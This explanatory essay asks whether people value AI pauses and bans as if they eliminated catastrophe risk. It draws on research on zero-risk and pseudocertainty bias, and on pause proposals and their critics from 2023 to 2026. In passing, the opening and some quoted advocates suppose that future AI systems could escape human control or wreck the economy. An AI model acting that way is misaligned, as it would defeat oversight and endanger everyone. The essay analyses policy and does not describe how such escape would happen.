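# Do people value AI pauses and bans as if they eliminated the risk?

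## What does it mean to value a pause as if it removed the risk?

Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating a small risk over a larger total reduction that leaves some risk. Suppose a town faces two unrelated dangers over the next ten years. A chemical plant has a 2% chance of a deadly explosion, a dam upstream has a 10% chance of bursting, and either disaster would kill the same number of people. The town can pay either to close the plant, which would eliminate the explosion risk, or to strengthen the dam, which would cut the chance of a burst to 5%. The chance of at least one disaster is now 11.8%, and it would fall to 10% if the plant closed or 6.9% if the dam were strengthened. Residents who choose to close the plant because they want at least one danger gone for good show zero-risk bias, and their choice leaves the total risk about three percentage points higher than strengthening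 the dam would.

Some people want governments to pause or ban advanced artificial intelligence (AI) development because they fear that future systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Others share the fear but would rather make AI safer gradually, through testing, security rules and research. A critic may suspect that supporters of a pause have made the same choice as the residents who close the plant, preferring a pause because it seems to eliminate the danger, while safety work seems only to reduce it.

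Closing the plant removes the risk from the plant, but a pause on AI might fail, end, or move the work elsewhere. A supporter could therefore be wrong about how much risk a pause removes, which is a factual mistake. Or the supporter could estimate the reduction about right and still overvalue it, which is closer to what psychologists mean by a bias.

### Pauses, bans and the risk that remains

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. That condition is called the exit standard, and it could be a demonstration that people can keep a more capable system under control. Training is the stage at which a developer runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to produce a model, so a pause can leave existing chatbots in use while delaying their successors. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end.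 Proposed bans usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and could leave much other AI research legal.

Residual risk is the probability of AI catastrophe that remains after a measure takes effect. If *p* is the probability without the measure and *r* is the residual risk, the measure removes *p* − *r*. Someone values a pause as if it removed the risk when they credit it with removing all of *p*.

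Leakage, overhang and displacement are three obvious reasons why *r* might be well above zero. Leakage is AI development that continues in secret or otherwise breaks the rules. Overhang is the stock of chips or methods that builds up unused during a pause and allows a fast jump afterwards. Displacement happens when the lead in AI shifts to developers or countries outside the pause, which may be less careful.

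Both *p* and *r* need a stated time period, because a pause might nearly remove the risk over one period but not over another. A strict two-year pause could reduce the chance of catastrophe during those two years to almost zero but leave the chance over the next fifty years about the same.

### What the experiments found

Most of this research measures people against a standard called expected utility. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, explain it with a traveller who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The traveller lists what could happen, multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each possible act, and picks the act with the highest total:

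EU(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × U(Xᵢ)

Here P(Eᵢ) is the probability of an event and U(Xᵢ) is the utility of the outcome if that event happens. In their example, the chance of sun is 60%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, compared with 1.0 for carrying it, so the traveller should leave it at home.

If a catastrophe would reduce utility by *L*, the formula values cutting its probability by five percentage points at 0.05 × *L*, whether the cut is from 50% to 45%, from 10% to 5%, or from 5% to zero. The formula adds nothing for reaching zero, so any extra value people place on it must have another explanation.

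People do seem to treat certainty as special. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) studied hypothetical choices under risk and concluded that people overweight outcomes they consider certain, relative to outcomes that are merely probable. They called this the certainty effect, and it conflicts with expected utility. For example, someone might prefer a sure $300 to an 80% chance of $400, but also prefer a 20% chance of $400 to a 25% chance of $300. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If U($300) is greater than 0.8 × U($400), then 0.25 × U($300) must be greater than 0.2 × U($400), so under expected utility the person should choose the $300 both times. They switch because the $300 is no longer certain, and losing that certainty matters more to them than expected utility allows.

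Whether people prefer a certain outcome can depend on whether it is described as a gain or a loss. Slovic and colleagues retell an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of college students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for sure and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600; 72% chose the sure programme. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would. This time 78% took the gamble, and only 22% chose the programme that 72% had favoured in the other wording. Supporters of an AI pause can likewise describe it as a sure escape from a danger, while opponents can describe it as a sure loss of the medicines and wealth that faster progress might have brought. So the certainty effect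 gives no general reason to expect people to overvalue a pause, because its influence depends a good deal on which description they have in mind.

#### Paying to reach zero

In *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) studied more than 1,500 consumers to estimate how much they would pay to reduce the risks from an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. The larger the reduction in risk, the less the consumers valued further reduction. But they would pay a premium for a reduction that eliminated one risk entirely, even though that pattern implies they should pay the least to remove the last units of risk.

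Viscusi and colleagues found no strong evidence that people would pay a further premium for eliminating several risks together. They also found that consumers valued avoiding an increase in risk much more than obtaining a reduction. This second result suggests an alternative explanation for strong feelings about AI. Someone who regards superintelligence as a new danger that companies propose to add to the world may value a pause highly because they see it as preventing an increase in risk, whether or not it eliminates the risk.

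Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) posed a similar choice about public policy to people with some influence over it. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, they mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, economists, environmentalists, experts on waste policy and the chief executives of oil and chemical companies. In one problem, two cities have leaking landfills. The larger city has two million people and eight cancer cases a year from the leak; the smaller has one million people and four cases. Funds are limited, and respondents had to rank three plans.

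| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial cleanup of both | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Complete cleanup of the smaller site | 8 to 6 (or 8 to 7) | 4 to 0 | 6 (or 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger site | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

Half of the respondents saw the version in which every plan prevents six cancer cases, and 18% of them ranked complete cleanup of the smaller site first. The other half saw the version in which complete cleanup prevents only five cases, which makes it the worst plan by that count. Still, 42% of them did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first.

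The 18% is weak evidence on its own, because respondents who saw no difference between the plans and ranked them at random would have put complete cleanup first a third of the time. The 42% is stronger evidence, because that question had a right answer if the aim was to prevent cancer, though 58% found it. A wish to treat the two cities fairly does not explain the result and, if anything, should have hidden some of the bias by pushing people away from complete cleanup. Partial cleanup of both sites leaves two cases per million people in each city, while the weaker version of complete cleanup leaves 3.5 per million in one city and none in the other.

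Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the preference most often, and economists and waste experts least often. Less than half of each group returned the questionnaire, from 8.9% of legislators to 44.5% of judges, so the respondents may not be representative of their professions. Baron and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from a mail survey why people answered as they did, and that conclusions about bias must stay tentative without laboratory work.

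#### Certain, provided that something else happens

The pseudocertainty effect is the tendency to treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some uncertain condition is met. It fits a pause better than the closed plant or the clean landfill does, because any protection a pause offers depends on the pause holding. Slovic and colleagues give the example of fire insurance. A policy that covers fire but not floods can be described as full protection against fire or as a partial reduction in the chance of losing the house. Tversky and Kahneman expected the policy to look more attractive when described as full protection against fire.

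Slovic and colleagues tested the idea by asking college students about a vaccine. Half of the students read that a disease would afflict 20% of the population and that the vaccine protected half of the people who received it. The other half read that the disease had two strains, each of which would afflict 10% of the population, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. In both cases, vaccination lowered a person's risk from 20% to 10%. Of the students who read about partial protection, 40% said they would get vaccinated, compared with 57% of those who read about complete protection against one strain.

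A gap of 17 percentage points appeared even though the students in the two-strain group had read, on the same page, that the vaccine did nothing against the other strain. In the landfill problem, eliminating a risk can have a practical benefit, because a town with a clean landfill can stop testing its water. The experiment is cleaner in that respect, since a student with complete protection against one strain gets no such benefit and still has the other strain to worry about.

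In the case of AI, one strain would correspond to development by companies that obey a pause, and the other to development by everyone else. "The pause stops dangerous training at every company it covers" may be true, and it may sound much better than "the pause cuts the total risk by half", even if both describe the same reduction in risk. This parallel is only a hypothesis, because the students were judging a vaccine for themselves, with probabilities that nobody disputed, and neither condition holds for AI.

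Later vaccine studies have mostly supported the effect and have begun to examine its cause. Li's doctoral dissertation, *100% of anything looks good*, reports that 470 participants preferred a vaccine 100% effective against infections that cause 70% of cancer cases to a vaccine 70% effective against infections that cause all of them. Each vaccine would prevent 70% of cases. In a second study, with 129 people, vaccines described with "100%" for either their effectiveness or the range of infections they covered did better than vaccines described without it. This suggested that the figure itself might attract people, even when it didn't refer to the certainty of protection.

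*Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*, a conference poster by Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2019), found less support for that last idea. The researchers showed 227 college students a set of vaccines that all had an overall effectiveness of about 70%. The vaccines ranged from 100% effective against 70% of the viruses, through 95% against 74%, to 70% against all of them. The researchers found a pseudocertainty effect but no separate effect of the number 100.

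Their two other studies tried to shrink the effect. In one, with 435 people recruited online, some participants also read a sentence giving the overall effectiveness against all strains, which reduced the effect among those who were good with numbers. In the other, with 285 college students, a pictograph, which shows the proportions directly, reduced the effect regardless of participants' skill with numbers. This suggests that many participants had not combined the two percentages and that the picture spared them the calculation, since it is hard to see why a picture of the same facts would weaken a simple preference for complete protection. The results therefore help distinguish a failure to do the calculation from a preference for zero risk. But they come from a poster, which has had less outside scrutiny than a journal article, so they are a promising lead more than an established result.

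All of these studies concern modest risks with known causes, and the participants mostly answered hypothetical questions. The studies make it plausible that some people overvalue a pause, but only evidence about AI can show how many do and by how much.

### When it makes sense to pay extra for zero

Slovic and colleagues agree with Tversky and Kahneman that the distinction people draw between reducing a risk and eliminating it is hard to justify as a guide to how they ought to choose. That seems right for the vaccine problem. Outside the laboratory, though, eliminating a risk often brings benefits that cutting it from 10% to 5% does not, and valuing those benefits is not a mistake.

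The simplest of them is an end to upkeep. Cleaning a landfill completely removes the need for fences, water tests and inspectors, which a half-clean one would require, possibly for decades. If monitoring a small leak costs nearly as much as monitoring a large one, eliminating the last of the leak saves money that earlier reductions could not.

Another benefit of eliminating a risk is that people can stop worrying about it. In insurance research by Slovic and colleagues, people were disinclined to worry about unlikely disasters. The researchers think this is understandable, because people have limited time and attention and "a finite reservoir of concern". A household that removes a danger, rather than halving it, can think about something else, and it is reasonable to pay for that.

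House prices give some idea of the sums involved. EPA (2017), a document on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website, draws on economic research into homes near the worst hazardous waste sites in the United States, those on the National Priorities List. Homes near these sites lost more than $10,000 in value, and researchers could measure losses three miles or more away. EPA takes these losses as an approximate measure of what the public would pay for complete cleanup, since that would presumably restore the old prices, although buyers might stay wary of a site with a bad name. Still, if buyers avoid any neighbourhood with a listed site, a homeowner gains much more from a cleanup that takes the site off the list than from one that halves the contamination and leaves it on.

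People may also distrust the numbers. An estimate that a measure halves the risk depends on a model that may be wrong, whereas an inspector can check by digging whether any waste is left at a site. A cautious person who gives less credit to reductions that are hard to verify will tend to prefer complete removal, and will sometimes be right to do so.

Finally, people's answers about risk may reflect their views about responsibility. Baron and colleagues asked whether a company should clean up its own harmless waste or spend the same money on dangerous waste that a bankrupt company had left near a growing town. About half of the respondents (51%) ranked cleaning up the harmless waste higher. That makes little sense as a way to protect health, but it fits the common view that companies should clean up their own waste, and the authors note that the law contains the same principle, "possibly for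 good reason". Someone might similarly support a ban on superintelligence because they think no company has the right to impose such a risk on everyone else, and calculating how much risk would remain under a ban would not change that view.

These reasons carry over to AI only in part. Upkeep counts against valuing a pause as if it removed the risk. A halt to training lasts only while somebody enforces it, so monitoring would begin with the pause, and some of the worry would remain for as long as anyone could evade or end it. A permanent ban that everyone came to accept might eventually bring peace of mind, but it would need enforcement too. Ease of checking gives a pause some support, because an inspector may find it easier to establish that a company has not trained a larger model than to establish that the larger model is safe. Another argument is that a risk that returns every year eventually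 adds up to near-certainty unless someone removes it. This too is an argument about total risk, and it doesn't depend on zero having any special appeal.

### Three errors that lead to the same choice

The claim that people treat a pause as if it removed the risk can mean several things, which an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% without any new measure. A pause has an even chance of holding. If it holds, the risk falls to zero, and otherwise it stays at 10%, so the overall risk with a pause is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10% = 5%. A strict licensing system for AI developers would certainly reduce the risk to 4%. Licensing therefore removes six percentage points of risk and the pause removes five. Ann, Bill and Carla care only about avoiding the catastrophe, but all three choose the pause.

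**Ann believes that a pause removes the risk.** Given that belief, she chooses correctly, since zero risk is better than 4%, but she is mistaken about how much a pause reduces the risk. A researcher could detect this by asking her how likely a catastrophe is with and without a pause over the same stated period. If she said near zero with a pause and 10% without one, her answers would reveal the belief. The researcher should state the period because Ann may be thinking only of the years when the pause is in force, and her answer could be reasonable for those years. She may also have reasons her critics lack for expecting a pause to hold. They would then disagree about evidence, and calling her belief a bias would not help settle the disagreement.

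**Bill knows that the pause leaves a 5% risk, more than licensing does, but he prefers it because only the pause offers a chance of complete safety.** His error is the closest to zero-risk bias. A taste for gambling does not excuse it, because the only final outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the pause makes catastrophe more likely.

To detect Bill's premium, a researcher needs his risk estimates as well as his choices, or has to set the estimates for him. The researcher could offer some people a measure that cuts the risk from 10% to 5% and others a measure that cuts it from 5% to zero, at the same cost, and see whether the second draws more support. To rule out the ordinary reasons for preferring zero, the question would have to say that monitoring continues in both cases. A closer copy of the vaccine problem would describe the same measure either as halving the total risk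 or as eliminating one of two equally large sources of it. If Bill still values elimination more after seeing the totals side by side, a failure to multiply is no longer a good explanation.

**Carla judges the pause only on the assumption that it holds.** She thinks the chances that governments could enforce a pause are about even. But when she compares the pause with licensing, she pictures a pause in force, compares zero risk with 4%, and picks the pause. She leaves out her own estimate of enforcement, whereas Ann has a false belief about enforcement and Bill has a special liking for zero. Judging by the effect of the pictographs, many people in the pseudocertainty experiments may be like Carla.

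Slovic and colleagues describe another experiment, in which they gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how complete it was. People whose diagram left out half of the causes rated it about as complete as people who saw the full diagram rated theirs. Professional car mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were about as insensitive to the omissions. A description of a pause that leaves out evasion, or what happens when the pause ends, may look just as complete to its readers.

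A researcher could test for Carla's error by varying the stated chance that a pause will hold. If 60% of people support the pause whether that chance is 90% or 30%, the figure isn't affecting their judgement. Another test would ask half of the participants to list ways a pause could fail before judging it. Lower support in that half would suggest that the others hadn't taken those failures into account, though it could also mean that the participants took the request as a hint about what the researcher wanted to hear. A third test, based on the extra sentence about overall effectiveness in the vaccine research, would be to state the remaining risk outright, which should change Carla's mind but not Bill's.

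People who support other policies can make Carla's error too. Her neighbour who prefers licensing may be assuming that the licensing office will always spot a dangerous model. The 4% in the example was certain by assumption, but no real safety measure can offer that certainty. A fair test would include the same questions about failure for both of them.

### Why a high value proves nothing by itself

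Valuing a pause very highly does not show that a person has made any of these errors. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, about eight billion people, and that a temporary, partly evaded pause would lower its probability from 10% to 5%. The pause would prevent 400 million deaths in expectation. A person who accepts those figures can also accept that the pause would have every failure the critics mention and would leave half the risk in place, and still rank it above almost any other public policy.

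Most of that value comes from the starting estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and agrees that a pause would halve it, arrives at 40 million deaths averted. The two people agree on how well a pause works but differ by a factor of ten on what it is worth. An observer who saw only how strongly each of them felt might wrongly conclude that the person with the higher estimate believes a pause would eliminate the risk.

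Whether someone shows zero-risk bias also depends on what they think the alternatives would do, because the bias means choosing to eliminate a risk over a larger reduction in risk. A person who thinks licensing would only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, because they doubt that anyone knows how to make such systems safe, is choosing the larger reduction when they choose a pause that they think would cut it to 5%. They may be too pessimistic about licensing, but that is a different mistake from zero-risk bias. So if pollsters find a large majority for a pause but don't ask what people expect it to do or what they would accept instead, the result is equally consistent with most people reasoning like Ann, Bill or Carla and with nobody having made a mistake.

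## What do advocates and opponents say a pause would achieve?

If advocates of a pause believe it would end the danger from AI, some of them have probably said so in writing. Since 2023 they have published open letters, a draft treaty, a bill in the US Congress and a plan to redesign computer chips, so readers can check what each proposal would stop and what its authors expect to go wrong. Opponents have also published their views, and some of their writing contains much the same mistake in reverse.

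### Seven proposals

Two of the best-known calls for a pause or ban are short public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in the magazine Nautilus, but the companies carried on. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

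Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wrote two longer texts in 2025. Its best-known members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, and they call for a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, presents a similar demand as a draft treaty. It describes how a coalition led by the United States and China could stop work on superintelligence and check that nobody resumed it.

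In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The same month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

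The most recent proposal is a "hardwired" pause. In November 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). The month before, he and more than two dozen colleagues had published a way to enforce such a halt. Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, so nobody could use the new chips to build a more capable system.

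| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who enforces it | What its authors say could go wrong, or must go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies are slow | All key actors must take part |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated | Not stated |
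| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | The race to superintelligence, worldwide | No fixed term | Major powers together | A country that stops alone falls behind |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Training above a set size, and research towards superintelligence | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Coalition led by the US and China | Secret projects, countries outside the treaty, better methods |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Advanced AI development for a time, superintelligence for good | Until a new department sets safety rules; the ban is permanent | The new federal department | The US must still seek agreements with other countries |
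| Amodei's essay (2026) | Nothing; progress slows | Until developers can credibly control their models | Evaluators inside companies, and a body to set standards | Rival companies and countries must cooperate |
| Hardwired pause (2026) | Production of chips that can train models | About ten years, perhaps longer | The US and China, through control of chip supply | Small-scale evasion; unfinished tools for checking |

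The treaty and the bill both limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². The bill's limit is ten times higher, at 10²⁵ operations in the House version, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the head of the new department would adjust it every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would therefore forbid a company from training another model with that many operations, while the Sanders–Casar pause would allow it unless the company broke some other clause of the bill.

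The bill's permanent ban may be broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", even without exceeding it.

### What would have to happen before a pause ended

The Sanders–Casar pause would end once the new department had its staff and had issued its rules, even if there had been no progress on controlling AI. Developers would then need federal approval to release advanced systems, so the remaining risk would depend largely on whether the department's tests could detect a dangerous model.

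Scher and colleagues' suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and there would have to be strong controls against misuse. Amodei's condition is looser. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* summarises it as keeping development slow until companies can credibly control how their models behave.

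The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months and did not specify what should happen next. A six-month delay could hardly have made later systems safe unless developers had used the time well, and the same is true of any longer pause that could end. Any lasting reduction in risk has to come from what researchers and governments do during the pause, so it is odd to credit the pause itself with removing the risk.

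### Where the authors admit that risk would remain

Scher and colleagues are the most open about the possibility that a pause could fail. They think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, "but it also might not be enough". They name countries outside the agreement and secret projects by member states as threats, and concede that "it's hard to predict how successful" their safeguards would be. They even anticipate a moment when leaders must choose between the danger that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the treaty and the danger of tearing up the treaty to build it themselves. They would have no reason to plan for that choice if they thought a pause removed the risk.

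They also list downsides the treaty would have even if it worked. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Their most confident claim is that the treaty would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now. But they warn that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

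The researchers behind the hardwired pause make similar admissions. Some of them write in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in the newspaper Mint, that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They accept that someone training a small model on a single computer "may be impossible to detect". In an interview with Nautilus, two of the researchers described further limits. William Fithian, a statistician, said that the tools for checking compliance would take time to become solid, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, said that the group had studied only a plan in which both the United States and China want to pause.

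Progress might also jump after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an analysis of how fast to develop AI, cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group warns that computing power left idle under an international agreement could bring very fast progress once the agreement ended.

Amodei promises the least. He has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, on the website Common Dreams, but he asks for a slowdown rather than a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, describes his plan as a mixture of evaluators placed inside companies and agreed checkpoints for new capabilities. The plan may be too weak, but he does not offer it as a way to eliminate the risk.

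### Where the danger seems simply to end

The slogans are less carefully worded. The sponsors' press release for their bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists the ways the act "will protect humanity". Casar adds that the act pushes for agreements "so that no one, anywhere, builds AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff and says, "You hit the brakes."

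In that comparison, braking removes the danger because there is only one car and its driver wants to stop. The comparison leaves out a second car and the possibility that the driver will have to start again some day. Somebody who judged the bill by the comparison alone could easily make Carla's error of thinking only about a pause that holds.

Krueger writes that he is "convinced we can stop AI". In the same article, he responds to the objection that rival governments would continue in secret, but claims only that his plan would make this much harder. He estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, which still allows for some they would miss. Krueger asks for an indefinite moratorium, while Holliday describes a temporary stop of perhaps ten years.

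The Sanders–Casar bill also provides for problems that the slogans leave out. People who try to get around the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The new department would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which would be needed only if somebody had built one despite the ban. The bill also directs the government to seek agreements with other countries, because an American law cannot stop development there.

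### What a text can show about its supporters

A detailed proposal can show that its authors know how a pause might fail, and so don't share Ann's mistaken belief that a pause takes the risk to zero, but it can't show how much weight they gave those failures when they made up their minds. Carla, for example, could write a long chapter on evasion and still picture a perfect pause every time she compared it with licensing.

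One possible sign of this is holding rival plans to a higher standard of proof. Scher and colleagues consider a short pause in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. They argue that nobody should be very confident it would succeed and call it "an irresponsible gamble". They acknowledge that nobody can be very confident their treaty would succeed either. But they believe the treaty has the better chance, so the disagreement is about which plan is more likely to succeed.

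Slogans are even weaker evidence of what speakers believe a policy would achieve. A senator with only one sentence will leave out a policy's limits whether or not he has thought about them, and his opponents do the same with theirs. If slogans matter here, it is mainly because they influence listeners, who may never see the treaty or the bill.

People's signatures are weak evidence of their reasons. The Los Angeles Times quotes two AI company employees who support the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He is objecting to gambling with other people's lives. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. He calls a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", but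 neither he nor Cerón Uribe says it would end the danger.

The people who write treaties are also unrepresentative of politicians and voters. In the landfill survey, waste experts preferred complete cleanup less often than legislators did. If AI is similar, politicians and voters could show a good deal of zero-risk bias even though specialists write careful texts.

### Restraint at any level of risk

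Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports what he calls capability restraint, meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI becomes more capable. But he criticizes some of his allies for sometimes talking as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the existential risk from misaligned AI were 1% or less, and without attention to how fast safety is improving. Some also suggest keeping a pause in place until there is something like a formal proof that further development is safe.

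He objects that waiting has its own risks. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a pause, and a safe superintelligence might have helped prevent it. Suppose the risk from such dangers is 0.1% a year, the figure Carlsmith uses, and that a safe superintelligence would end them. A ten-year pause then adds about one percentage point of risk. If the risk from AI starts at 1%, even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would only offset that added risk. If it starts at 20% and research removes one point a year, the pause removes ten points of AI risk and adds one point of other risk. Carlsmith thinks that figures like these favour at least a few years of delay, if the pause works as intended.

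A preference for zero risk could do real damage because it might determine when a pause ends. If, after 20 years, research is removing only 0.05 points of AI risk a year while other dangers still add 0.1, each further year of pause raises the total risk. Someone who insisted on waiting until the AI risk was completely gone would be making the same choice as the residents who close the chemical plant and leave the dam weak. The Statement on Superintelligence would require waiting that long only if "safely" were read very strictly. Otherwise, scientists could agree that a project was safe enough while some risk remained.

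Carlsmith complains about how advocates sometimes talk, but doesn't indicate how many of them talk that way. Examples of something close to it are easy to find, though. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the US House in Michigan in 2026, said in a video reported by Common Dreams that "even a 5% chance" of an escaped bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great, and concluded that the country needed a pause. Scher and colleagues similarly call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

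A limit on acceptable risk cannot by itself settle whether to pause. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk if development continues and a 6% risk with a pause. A rule against any risk above 5% rejects both options. To prefer the pause, a person also has to judge that 6% is better than 10%, and that comparison is enough without the rule. Scher and colleagues make such a comparison when they argue that racing ahead is more dangerous than their treaty, even with all its faults. In the remarks that Common Dreams quotes, Lawrence doesn't estimate how much risk would remain under a pause. He may have thought it obvious that less racing means less risk, or he may have assumed that a pause would leave no risk.

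### Rejecting a pause because it would be imperfect

Carlsmith is at least as critical of opponents. Some of them accept that in some realistic situations humanity would survive only by greatly slowing AI development, but still oppose slowing it. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those situations.

Opponents of a pause often argue that some AI development would continue despite it. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an essay in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news outlet, accepts that AI carries immense risks but argues that treaties cannot meaningfully reduce them. Its main evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have built them since.

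Those four failures do not show that the treaty achieved nothing, because its effect depends on how many countries would have built a bomb without it. The essay addresses this by arguing that American promises of protection persuaded most allies not to build one and did far more than the treaty. A historian could test that causal claim, but the four failures alone do not show that treaties don't work. The invented pause that Ann, Bill and Carla considered still halved the risk, even though it had an even chance of failing completely.

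The nuclear comparison shows a weakness in the case for a pause. The world has so far survived nine nuclear-armed states, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, one successful evader could undo the whole effort, and an AI treaty would need a much better record than the nuclear one. Even a treaty that broke down after 15 years would have allowed 15 years of research, but their value would depend on how quickly safety was improving.

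### Arguing against a pause that few advocates want

Another way to dismiss a pause is to assume that only one country would observe it. Scott Alexander satirises this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that each side could check and enforce. The opponent replies, "We can't unilaterally pause AI! China would destroy us!" The supporter then asks whether the real objection is that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, that the world would lose too many of AI's benefits, or that people would lose the chatbots they already use. The supporter responds to each possibility, but the opponent only repeats that a unilateral pause would be foolish.

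The dialogue is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often real debates go this way, but the supporter's quotations are real. The supporter says, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause by treaty and says that China must sign it. Yudkowsky's book states that "The goal is not to have your country unilaterally cease AI research". Krueger describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world.

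The Sanders–Casar bill is an exception. It would stop advanced development in the United States whether or not China had agreed to anything, and seek agreements in the meantime. Casar has acknowledged objections to a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal, according to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, in Roll Call (2026). Opponents who cite China against this bill are responding to what it would do, and can reject it without making the mistake that Alexander mocks. In the Roll Call report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

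Some opponents have objected to a pause that the people they were criticizing had not requested. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask for one at the time. He writes that many opponents began by ignoring that distinction. *The Perils of Pausing AI* quotes the letter's request accurately but then groups it with Sanders's demands and dismisses them all as solutions that "will not work".

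Tools for slowing AI development are worth having if there is a fair chance that governments will need them, even if they never use them. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes preserving governments' ability to restrain AI in case they conclude that further development is too dangerous, because they could lose that ability by waiting.

### Treating continued development as the safe choice

Opponents can also list the risks of a pause without considering the risks of not pausing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares both. In Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom's 2026 analysis, people die during each year of delay whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, so a pause is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh those deaths. This reasoning tends to favour short pauses over long ones. It doesn't support the idea that continuing is safe, because it counts the chance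 that superintelligence kills everyone as a risk of continuing.

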